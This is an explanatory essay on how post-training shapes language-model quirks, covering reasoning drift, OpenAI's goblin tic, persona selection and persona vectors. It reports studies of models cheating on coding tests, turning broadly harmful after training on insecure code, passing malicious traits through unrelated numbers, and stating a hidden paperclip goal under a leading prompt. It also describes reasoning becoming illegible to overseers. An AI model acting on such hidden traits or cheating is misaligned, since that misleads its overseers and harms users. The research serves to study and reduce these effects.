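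The drop under RLVR, from 3.19 to 3.06, may not be real. Every PersonaGym score is a multiple of 1/32, to within rounding, which would happen if two judges each gave one whole-number rating to each of the 16 personas. If so, the RLVR drop is a total of four points across 32 ratings, compared with 21 points under SFT.

RLVR did worse than SFT on one of the five PersonaGym measures. The score for linguistic habits, meaning the tone and vocabulary typical of the persona, fell from 2.44 to 2.13 under RLVR and to 2.31 under SFT. RLVR raised the scores on three of the other measures, and its average over all five rose from 2.76 to 2.79. The model seems to have lost some of the persona's way of speaking while largely keeping the persona's identity.

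In the persona-mixed runs, role-play consistency ended above its starting level, even though the reward didn't depend on role-play any more than it did in plain RLVR. Whether an unscored ability declines can therefore depend on whether the training prompts call for it. Oh and colleagues say that their theory doesn't predict the role-play results, but their sample answers suggest a mechanism. Refusing to answer never earns a reward, but a correct answer earns it even in a child's voice. Asked as a kindergartener for the distance between two points, the untrained model says that its teacher has only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, and gives no answer. After plain RLVR, it begins with the same excuse but then applies the Pythagorean theorem. After persona-mixed RLVR, it says that a friend who is good at maths helped with the square root, and gets the right answer. The SFT model also gets the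 right answer, but doesn't talk like a child at all.

### How the wording of reasoning drifts

A persona prompt tells the model how to sound, but RLVR usually places no constraint on the wording of the reasoning a model writes before answering, and that wording can become strange. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation group METR, that contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. Mixing languages adds variety, so answer-only training doesn't always make text more uniform.

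Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average, over prompts, of KL(human, model), where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. They prove that RL that rewards only the answer, without a KL penalty, allows unlimited drift. For example, a policy could always give the right answer, but only after the least human-like reasoning possible. Mixing more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the reward, but drift grows without bound. Under SFT, drift has a finite limit, because the model must keep predicting a fixed set of texts at least as well as it did at the start.

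This proves only that the reward doesn't prevent drift, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, not that training tends to cause it. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may have to be sacrificed for performance. That doesn't follow, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does is infinitely far from human language by this measure, even if it reasons in perfect English. Better evidence for a trade-off comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers, who found that penalising the mixing of languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

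Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, each five times with RLVR and five times with SFT. They cut the models' reasoning off at ten points and asked other models to guess where it was heading, without showing them the question. The area between the two methods' legibility curves was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, where negative values mean the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. For Qwen it was 0.02, which is almost no difference. The pattern was similar when they compared versions with matching accuracy.

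They attribute Qwen's result to how little it had to learn. Before training, it reached the right answer to about 61% of the problems but often carried on writing further questions, so much of its improvement to 79% came from learning to stop. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, which must have required new behaviour. On this account, drift is a side effect of searching for new ways to solve problems. But with only three models, any other difference between Qwen and the rest could explain the result equally well.

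The sample texts show the drift at this scale. The SFT version of Llama calculates a grooming bill in two short lines. The RLVR version calls the $100 charge "the total cost of the dog", subtracts the discount and correctly gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. It also begins sentence after sentence with "The number of". Gemma writes "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row. In another problem it says that Lily has 100 friends when she has 50, but still gets the right total. These odd phrases don't lower the reward, so nothing in training removes them.

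Some of the measured gap may come from wordiness. If a model restates the facts before calculating, the first half of its reasoning contains less of the calculation, which makes the answer harder to guess even if the language is clear. The comparison is also with SFT on GSM8K's own solutions, so it doesn't show how far RLVR moved each model from its original style.

Sullivan and Koller then had models read the reasoning of others trained the same way with different random seeds. For both Llama and Gemma, the RLVR versions understood each other less well than the SFT versions did, which suggests that the RLVR runs had drifted apart. Each run can therefore become more uniform even as the runs diverge. This fits the role of chance in the toy model and would be hard to explain if RL removed everything the task didn't require.

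Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion, but the cause is less clear. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models progressively longer portions to continue from. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came second to last in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, came first, so high accuracy doesn't require unhelpful reasoning. The measure also can't distinguish strange wording from terse wording that skips steps a weaker model needs.

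*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding other rewards to the outcome reward during training did not preserve the linguistic diversity of the reasoning.

It is unclear how much of the strange language is useless. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. If those passages help the model, they are not reward-neutral, and heavier training would tend to keep them. A popular explanation is that RL encourages models to compress their language, but the forum post *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* disputes this, based on a small experiment. People also disagree about how typical the strangest examples are. In the comments on another post, *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant accepts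 that the weirdness is real but calls the published examples cherry-picked. Another argues that Claude's reasoning is readable because Anthropic's training puts pressure on it. If so, its readability is little evidence of what answer-only rewards would do.

A peculiar style can also appear in text meant for people. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the English of Claude Code and other coding agents. These agents use terms such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" much more often than engineers do, and in unusually compressed sentences. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. Nobody has shown that answer-only rewards produced this dialect, and companies also train their models' replies in other ways.

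The same model can use both odd and ordinary language. According to a summary on Belshaw's blog (2026), Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sometimes use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long RL runs, then return to normal language when responding to people. Someone who read only the replies would have missed these habits.

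## Quirks that training creates and passes to later models

Rewards for correct answers mostly affect quirks indirectly, but a reward for style can create one directly. The quirk can then outlast the reward, because companies train new models partly on text that older models wrote. OpenAI's goblins probably spread in both ways.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the chatbot's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

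The habit became harder to ignore with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the goblin mentions were concentrated in one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) described a wise, unapologetically nerdy mentor with a playful way of speaking. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

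A model instructed to be playful will use more odd metaphors, but this doesn't explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from RL training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure doesn't show how large the advantage was, but even a small one can add up over a long training run.

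OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But it found that as training progressed, words such as "goblin" became more common both with and without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse outputs from RL as examples for SFT, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This creates a feedback loop, because a model that often mentions goblins produces examples that mention them, and training on those examples makes a later model more likely to do the same.

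GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. The copied examples could explain this, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects.

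For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It was too late to do this for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, recorded by Willison (2026) on his blog, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". People noticed it soon after the release, before OpenAI explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

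An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. An instruction also does not always suppress a trained habit completely. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, after which it accepted all of them. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

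### How a word can profit from a reward for something else

OpenAI's audit compared whole responses, so it does not show whether the Nerdy reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or only the playful style that tends to come with it. This makes little difference in the short run, because RL raises the probability of a whole response that scores above average, including words that did nothing to earn the score. Geneticists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a useless gene variant spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

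The two explanations predict different results over a longer training run. Suppose 10% of playful responses and 1% of plain ones mention a goblin, and the reward depends only on playfulness. If training raises the playful share from 20% to 90%, the goblin rate rises from 2.8% to 9.1%. It can't go much higher, because even an entirely playful model would mention goblins in only 10% of its responses. Without a KL penalty, the toy model of RL predicts that the rate would then slowly fall, because playful responses without goblins are more common than those with them and earn the same reward. If the reward instead favours the word itself, the rate keeps rising.

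Human judges can also introduce quirks by accident. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines words that models use far more than people do, and reports that models trained on human feedback use some of these words considerably more than models without that training. In an experiment, human evaluators also preferred texts with many of these words to texts with few. It is unclear whether this preference reflects who the evaluators were or the task of rating texts. Either way, training harder on such ratings should make models use these words more.

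### From one prompt to every prompt

Goblin mentions rose by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, yet remained concentrated in Nerdy responses. The softmax formula gives a simple explanation. Adding an amount d to the logit of a rare word multiplies the word's probability by about e^d, whatever that probability was before. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 3 of every 1,000 responses with the Nerdy prompt and in 4 of every 100,000 without it. If training adds 1.1 to the logit everywhere, both rates triple, to 9 in 1,000 and 12 in 100,000. The habit has grown in every context, but if 2.5% of responses are Nerdy, about two thirds of the new goblin mentions still appear there. We would therefore expect an equal proportional rise if training changed something that all the prompts share.

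Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how far a habit spreads in a more controlled way, though with SFT instead of RL. They had a language model write answers that always included the word "Goblin", then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on these answers. Each model saw only one of 15 system prompts during training. They measured the spread as

narrowness = goblin rate under the training prompt − average goblin rate under the other prompts,

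leaving out any prompt that explicitly asked for the behaviour. A model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under most other prompts too, while some of the more unusual prompts kept the habit largely to themselves.

They suspected that this depends on how close a prompt is to the model's default character, the one it shows without a system prompt. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt's average was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be. Across four habits (goblins, sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests), the mean correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. With 120 fine-tuned models, the relationship is probably not due to chance, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

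They also tested which parts of a conversation the habit depends on by replacing a trained model's activity at chosen words with the untrained model's. Doing this at the system prompt removed much of the habit when it was narrow. When it was broad, the short marker that opens the assistant's turn mattered more. Every conversation contains that marker, so a habit that depends on it can appear in any conversation.

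In a further experiment, the researchers moved a playful system prompt closer to the default before teaching the model a habit under it. They used unrelated web text to train the model to respond under that prompt as it would without one. The narrowness of sycophancy then fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points and that of cheating from 18.5 to about zero, but that of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Goblins learned under the playful prompt therefore mostly stayed there. This need not conflict with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI's goblins were also narrow by this measure. Narrowness is the difference between two rates, so a habit at 60% under one prompt and 0.5% elsewhere counts as narrow even if 0.5% is a huge increase.

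A reward can also shift something more general than vocabulary. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) used RL to maximise a model's payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. With common textbook payoffs, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Trained against a cooperative opponent, the model learned to defect.

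They then ran three tests that were not used in training. In the Dictator Game, a player divides a sum with someone who has no say in the split. Social Value Orientation measures how someone weighs their own gain against another person's. The third was a narcissism questionnaire. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the model before RL.

The reward did not require this, because a rule as narrow as "defect in this game" would have earned just as much. The Dictator Game alone would be weak evidence that the model's preferences changed, since the model could have learned to collect as many points as possible in anything that looks like a game. That explanation works less well for a questionnaire, which has no points to collect. According to the persona selection model, training a model to behave in a certain way also gives it the other traits of a character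 who would behave that way.

Such spreading can be avoided. Zhao, Wu and colleagues added a KL penalty that ties the model to a reference persona while RL teaches it a task. In their experiment, ordinary RL led models to cheat in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. But a developer has to decide in advance which persona to protect, and OpenAI didn't know about its goblin problem until it was widespread.

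### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can filter out goblins by searching for the word, but this wouldn't work for a trait that passes from one model to another through text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nature published their paper in 2026.

Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the best-known experiment. The researchers trained one model, the teacher, to like owls and had it continue sequences of whole numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on these numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said the owl. They repeated the experiment with teachers that gave malicious answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still became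 more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering left some meaningful references to the trait in the data. Cloud replies that even the teacher does no better than chance at matching numbers to traits. This makes an obvious code unlikely, though a statistical pattern that neither model can identify could still carry the trait.

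The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had very similar underlying models, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same original model. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let g be the direction in weight space that most quickly increases a model's preference for owls, and suppose a little training moves the teacher's weights by εg. The teacher's output on a number prompt then changes by approximately εJg, where J is the matrix that converts small weight changes into output changes.

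The student starts from the teacher's original weights. One small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's moves its weights by ηεJᵀJg, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The change in the student's liking for owls is proportional to the overlap between this movement and g:

g · (ηεJᵀJg) = ηε |Jg|².

Because a squared length can't be negative, copying the teacher's numbers never makes the student like owls less, and it makes the student like them more unless g has no effect on numbers. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference in output is unrelated to owls, and copying could make the student like them more or less. The calculation covers only small steps, and it doesn't show that the effect is large.

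Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it is often small and easy to lose. They prompted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to love a particular animal, had it write 10,000 number sequences, and discarded any that contained other text. They then trained a student on the rest using LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights W₀, the result is

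W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the addition and B and A are two thin matrices. The rank r limits how complicated the addition can be.

Before training, 1.3% of the model's answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" mentioned owls. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls, this rose to 10.9% at rank 8 and 21.4% at rank 64, but fell to 2.1% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the easiest way for the student to reproduce the numbers is to learn the teacher's preference, whereas a less restricted student can learn the numbers directly.

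The effect also depended on the prompt. The figures above come from students that had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. Without that prompt in testing, mentions of owls stayed at about 1% at every rank. For cats and eagles, most of the effect came from the single word "Qwen" in the prompt. Most of the preference remained when the researchers applied the LoRA addition only at that word, and very little remained when they applied it everywhere else. Llama 3.1 showed almost no subliminal learning. In Qwen, training on numbers from a cat-loving model even reduced mentions of cats at high ranks, from 9.5% to about 1%, so the guarantee for small steps doesn't extend to a whole training run.

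Subliminal learning may not always be an artefact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got strong, consistent results when they trained OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, but it could use LoRA, in which case the two sets of results wouldn't conflict. If the effect does vanish whenever training adjusts all the weights, though, it can't do much to pass quirks between generations of large models. The goblin quirk could pass to later models without subliminal learning because the word itself was in the training data.

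### Writing styles are easy to inherit

Plain imitation passes on traits far more reliably. Studying it requires a way to measure a model's overall style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text, using 10,000 responses each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek to the same prompts. The classifier identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

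Vocabulary accounts for much of this. When the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each response, a classifier could still tell which model had written it 88.9% of the time. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". But the models' responses also differed in content. The classifier's accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses, and 91.8% after they were translated into Chinese. Even with one-paragraph summaries, it was 58.1%.

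Some of this individuality comes from pretraining. Sun and colleagues could tell four pretrained models apart 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the finished versions. The two figures come from different kinds of prompt, so the gap only roughly indicates what post-training adds. Still, training on similar data for the same objective doesn't lead to one common style.

Two further experiments show how easily models pick up style from training data. In the first, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Gemma models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, they fine-tuned one pretrained Qwen model on Llama's answers and a copy of it on Gemma's. Despite their shared origin, a classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the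 time.

So after SFT on another model's text, most of what the classifier could detect came from that text rather than from the original model. Unlike subliminal learning, this transfer works between models from different companies with different starting weights. But the experiments measured style, not deeper preferences, and a model can copy ChatGPT's phrasing without copying its values.

Released models also resemble each other in ways that could come from shared data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training and then tested it on Grok's responses, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that Grok learned from ChatGPT's text, because the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained to recognize, and ChatGPT's style may have been the closest to average.

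### How old text gets into new models

Companies have good reasons to train new models on text from older ones, and most of Olmo 3's SFT examples came from other models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a related practice: a company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers and keeps the successful attempts. The company then adds these to the next model's pretraining data, or to the examples that prepare it for RL. Text from an earlier assistant can therefore enter during pretraining, before anyone has tried to give the new model a character.

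Selecting for success removes only traits associated with failure, so a harmless quirk like the goblins would survive. Trying to filter out a trait directly can also fail. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's positive attitude toward some target, even though another language model had screened the training data and had been told what to look for.

Quirks may also pass to later models through public text about AI. People write about how Claude or ChatGPT behaves, and a new model pretrained on those descriptions may treat them as describing itself. Forethought cites experiments in which models trained on text about badly behaved AI systems behaved worse themselves, although post-training mostly undid this. The many web pages about ChatGPT's goblins could have a similar effect on a future ChatGPT, but this is speculation.

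Forethought acknowledges that it is hard to say how strong this inheritance is. Its article suggests that companies can probably overcome it for behaviours that are easy to notice and define, by creating training data that shows the opposite. The goblins were a very easy trait to notice, yet OpenAI still took several months to trace them. More abstract attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

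### Following a habit through several models

Some simple arithmetic shows how inheritance changes the effect of heavy training. Suppose a fraction f of a new model's SFT examples comes from its predecessor, and the remaining examples never mention goblins. Suppose also that SFT reproduces the frequency of goblins in its data, and that RL then multiplies this frequency by a. While the habit is rare,

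goblin rate in the new model = a × f × goblin rate in the old model.

If RL doesn't change how often the model mentions goblins, a is 1. With half of the examples coming from the predecessor (f = 0.5), the habit then halves with every new model and falls to an eighth of its original rate after three. This decline comes from dilution by other text, since no training run has selected against goblins. If RL instead multiplies the rate by 2.75, which would match the 175% rise after GPT-5.1, the habit grows by 37.5% per model despite the dilution. The habit grows if a × f is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

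In practice, companies also train on examples from older models. They may keep good answers for years, so a habit could return after training has removed it. If a long RL run completely eliminated the goblin habit but the next model learned from answers saved before that run, the new model would start with the habit again.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues make both halves of this cycle plausible. Fine-tuning Llama and Gemma on ChatGPT's dialogues removed most of their distinctive style, and fine-tuning a different model on saved Llama answers gave it a Llama-like style. The goblin case is less clear. Mentions fell in March 2026 because OpenAI withdrew a prompt, not because training had removed the habit. Still, the increase in GPT-5.5 shows that removing goblins from one model's output doesn't keep them out of the next model's.

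A single training run is therefore not enough to show whether heavy training strips away useless traits, because the next run can restore a trait that was removed, and a trait that was left alone can later disappear through dilution. To find out whether the goblins are really gone, a developer would have to test the current model, search the saved training data, and check the rewards for the next model.

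## Personas and preferences inherited from pretraining

OpenAI traced its models' talk of goblins to a reward, and later models could copy the habit from earlier ones. But Claude models sometimes write as if they had human ancestors, and Google's Gemma models express despair over number puzzles, although no known reward encourages either. The most likely source is the human writing that models learn to predict in pretraining. If so, these traits were available before post-training began, and post-training could have kept, changed or removed them.

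### Choosing one character out of many

The main account of this inheritance is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires some grasp of what the people in it want and how they talk. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea as their own, and they are unsure how complete it is or whether it will hold as developers use more RL.

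On Marks and colleagues' account, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt, including in ways the example doesn't show. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. In another, a model trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm humans. Neither behavior helps with the training task. On this account, the models acquire such traits because they belong to the character who best fits the examples.

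The strictest version treats training as Bayesian updating over characters:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that the character would produce the training examples.

This has the same form as the style filter for RL, with the probability of the examples in place of the reward factor. Suppose 20% of the characters who might answer a programming question are patient experts, and 60% of the experts but only 30% of the others say they are pleased when they fix a bug. At first, 36% of all the characters say this. If the training examples show patient, expert help but always stop before the bug is fixed, the weight moves to the experts and the figure rises to 60%. More examples of the same kind don't change it, because the remaining characters are all equally likely to produce them.

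The outcome is very different if the examples include the ending and it is always plain. If a pleased expert would leave out the remark half the time, each example halves the odds of the pleased expert relative to one who never makes the remark. After ten examples, the pleased share falls from 60% to about 0.15%. Real training is much less efficient, but the calculation shows that more training should strip away a trait if the examples would have looked different had the character had it. RLVR provides no such evidence against a pleased remark.

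Inoculation prompting offers some support for the persona selection model. If researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompts to ask for it, the model no longer becomes broadly harmful. The persona selection model explains this easily, because a person who writes insecure code on request needn't be malicious. But the results of Zhao, Wu and colleagues on goblins suggest another explanation: a habit learned under an unusual prompt may appear only under that prompt.

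### Human habits without a known reward

Language models sometimes talk as if they were human, which Marks and colleagues attribute to the large number of human characters in pretraining text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro and making mistakes while copying a number by hand. The phrase "our bodies" could equally come from people who wrote examples for supervised fine-tuning, but they probably had no reason to write examples about the blazer or the laptop.

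Models also draw on fictional AI systems. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The experiment shows that the model can still write such a character, but because the opening was so leading, it does not show that the model has a stable disposition to pursue the goal.

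Some inherited traits may even reduce performance, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's panic in Pokémon seems to. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model's reasoning keeps returning to healing its team or escaping from the dungeon, and at times it stops using its pathfinding tool. If the panic causes this lapse, post-training has failed to remove a harmful trait. But Gemini's training may have included few games this long, in which case it would rarely have penalised the panic.

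### Trait directions that form early in pretraining

The persona selection model implies that a model has internal representations of traits such as rudeness before post-training starts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in 17 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

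A model that has had only pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions to show or avoid a trait, so the researchers described a character called Alex, either as someone who wants to cause harm or as someone with a strong ethical compass. The model then continued a hypothetical situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low on either. They computed the persona vector v from the remaining evil and good continuations by the usual subtraction.

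To test the vector, they added it to the activity h at one layer while the model wrote continuations of 20 new, neutral situations:

h → h + c × μ × v/|v|.

Here μ is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of μ. The size of the activity changes greatly during pretraining, so without μ, the same push could be overwhelming in one saved copy of the model and negligible in another. The steering effect is the average trait score with the vector minus the average score without it. In the fully pretrained model, steering raised the evil score from about 2 to 14 on average, so the vectors have a real but limited effect.

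Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. Evil approached its full effect almost immediately, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

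Post-training changed the strength of the vectors' effects. SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector, perhaps because SFT examples are polite. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

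This conclusion is too strong. A model needs some representation of cruelty to summarise a crime novel or recognise a cruel request, so the direction would be useful even to an assistant that is never cruel. The direction's survival shows that the model can still portray cruelty, but it doesn't show that the Assistant is cruel.

A smaller steering effect doesn't necessarily mean that a trait has become rarer. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's preference training made the model drop correct answers more often under pressure, even though steering with the sycophancy vector had less effect after the same stage. The two results are compatible because they concern different forms of sycophancy, and because a vector can add less of a trait that is already common without steering.

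The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through its pretraining, had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The vectors also depend on the extraction method. Dialogues, short stories and descriptions of Alex produced three evil vectors with cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each made the model's text more evil, so there is no single "evil direction" for post-training to keep or erase.

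Another method compares all the features researchers can find in a model before and after post-training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses crosscoders, which describe the activity of two models with one shared list of features. This helps identify features that only one model uses. Marks and colleagues report that under 1% of the features in that study were specific to the post-trained model. In this and similar work, the new features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

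Marks and colleagues caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, current methods would tend to miss the new ones and exaggerate how much a model inherits. The percentage is also a poor measure of influence, because a single new feature for refusal could affect the response to every harmful request.

### How post-training changes responses to personas

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how being told to answer as a certain kind of person affects a model before and after post-training. They gave a model the same question twice, with two possible answers, and changed one fact about the person it was supposed to be, such as their tolerance for risk. The persona effect is the resulting change in

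ln[P(answer A)/P(answer B)].

They did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a pretrained model and a post-trained version of it.

After training, the average size of the effects was 0.76 to 4.96 times the original, depending on the pair. Suppose a pretrained model chooses the riskier option 50% of the time as a cautious person and 60% as a bold one. Multiplying this effect by 4.96 would raise the second figure to 88%, and multiplying it by 0.76 would lower it to 58%. The effects mostly kept their direction, so an attribute that made an answer more likely before training usually still did so afterwards.

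In Olmo 3, SFT amplified the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effects of gender shrank for all three question types (opinions, decisions and social judgements). Developers often try to reduce gender stereotypes, which might explain the exception, but Zhou and colleagues don't identify a cause.

Post-training may amplify persona effects partly by making models more confident. A model that answers everything more decisively shows larger persona effects even if it plays the personas no better. Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with human answers to US surveys. The post-trained version was always more responsive to personas, but it matched people less well in six of eight comparisons. Adjusting each model's overall confidence almost eliminated this disadvantage.

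For three models, they also measured the change at each stage of post-training. The table shows how much of the persona effects after each stage would be missed by assuming the stage changed nothing, as a percentage of the effects' total squared size. Tülu 3 is an assistant built on Llama 3.1. The final stage for Olmo 3 is RLVR.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 33.7% | 10.1% | 2.3% |
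| Olmo 3 | 37.3% | 23.3% | 1.0% |
| Tülu 3 | 38.5% | 17.5% | 1.8% |

SFT rearranged the effects most. DPO mostly scaled them by a common factor. In Olmo 3, it made them 1.8 times as large on average, and a single multiplier accounted for nearly three quarters of the squared change. The final stage barely changed them, which fits the small changes in role-play that Oh and colleagues saw after RLVR. This is evidence that RL on checkable answers can leave unscored tendencies unchanged, but a much longer run might change them. The test also covers only personas that a prompt assigns, and a model's default character might change in other ways.

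### Distress that post-training can raise or lower

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared how several models express emotion by default before and after post-training. They gave nine models questions, including unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. A Gemma reply that included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem" scored 6. In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of results from the largest Gemma 3 model scored at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

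To find out where the frustration came from, researchers had pretrained and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partial replies. These were the openings of Gemma's frustrated replies, paraphrased by Claude to reduce any bias from Gemma's style. The three pretrained models were broadly similar. On non-numerical questions, pretrained OLMo produced high frustration 14% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training then reduced frustration in OLMo and Qwen and increased it in Gemma. When the opening was still neutral, the share of Gemma's continuations showing high frustration rose from 2% before post-training to 6% after, while finished OLMo and Qwen produced none.

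Pretraining therefore seems to make all three models able to express distress, but it doesn't determine how much the finished assistant expresses. The cause of the difference is unknown because Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training.

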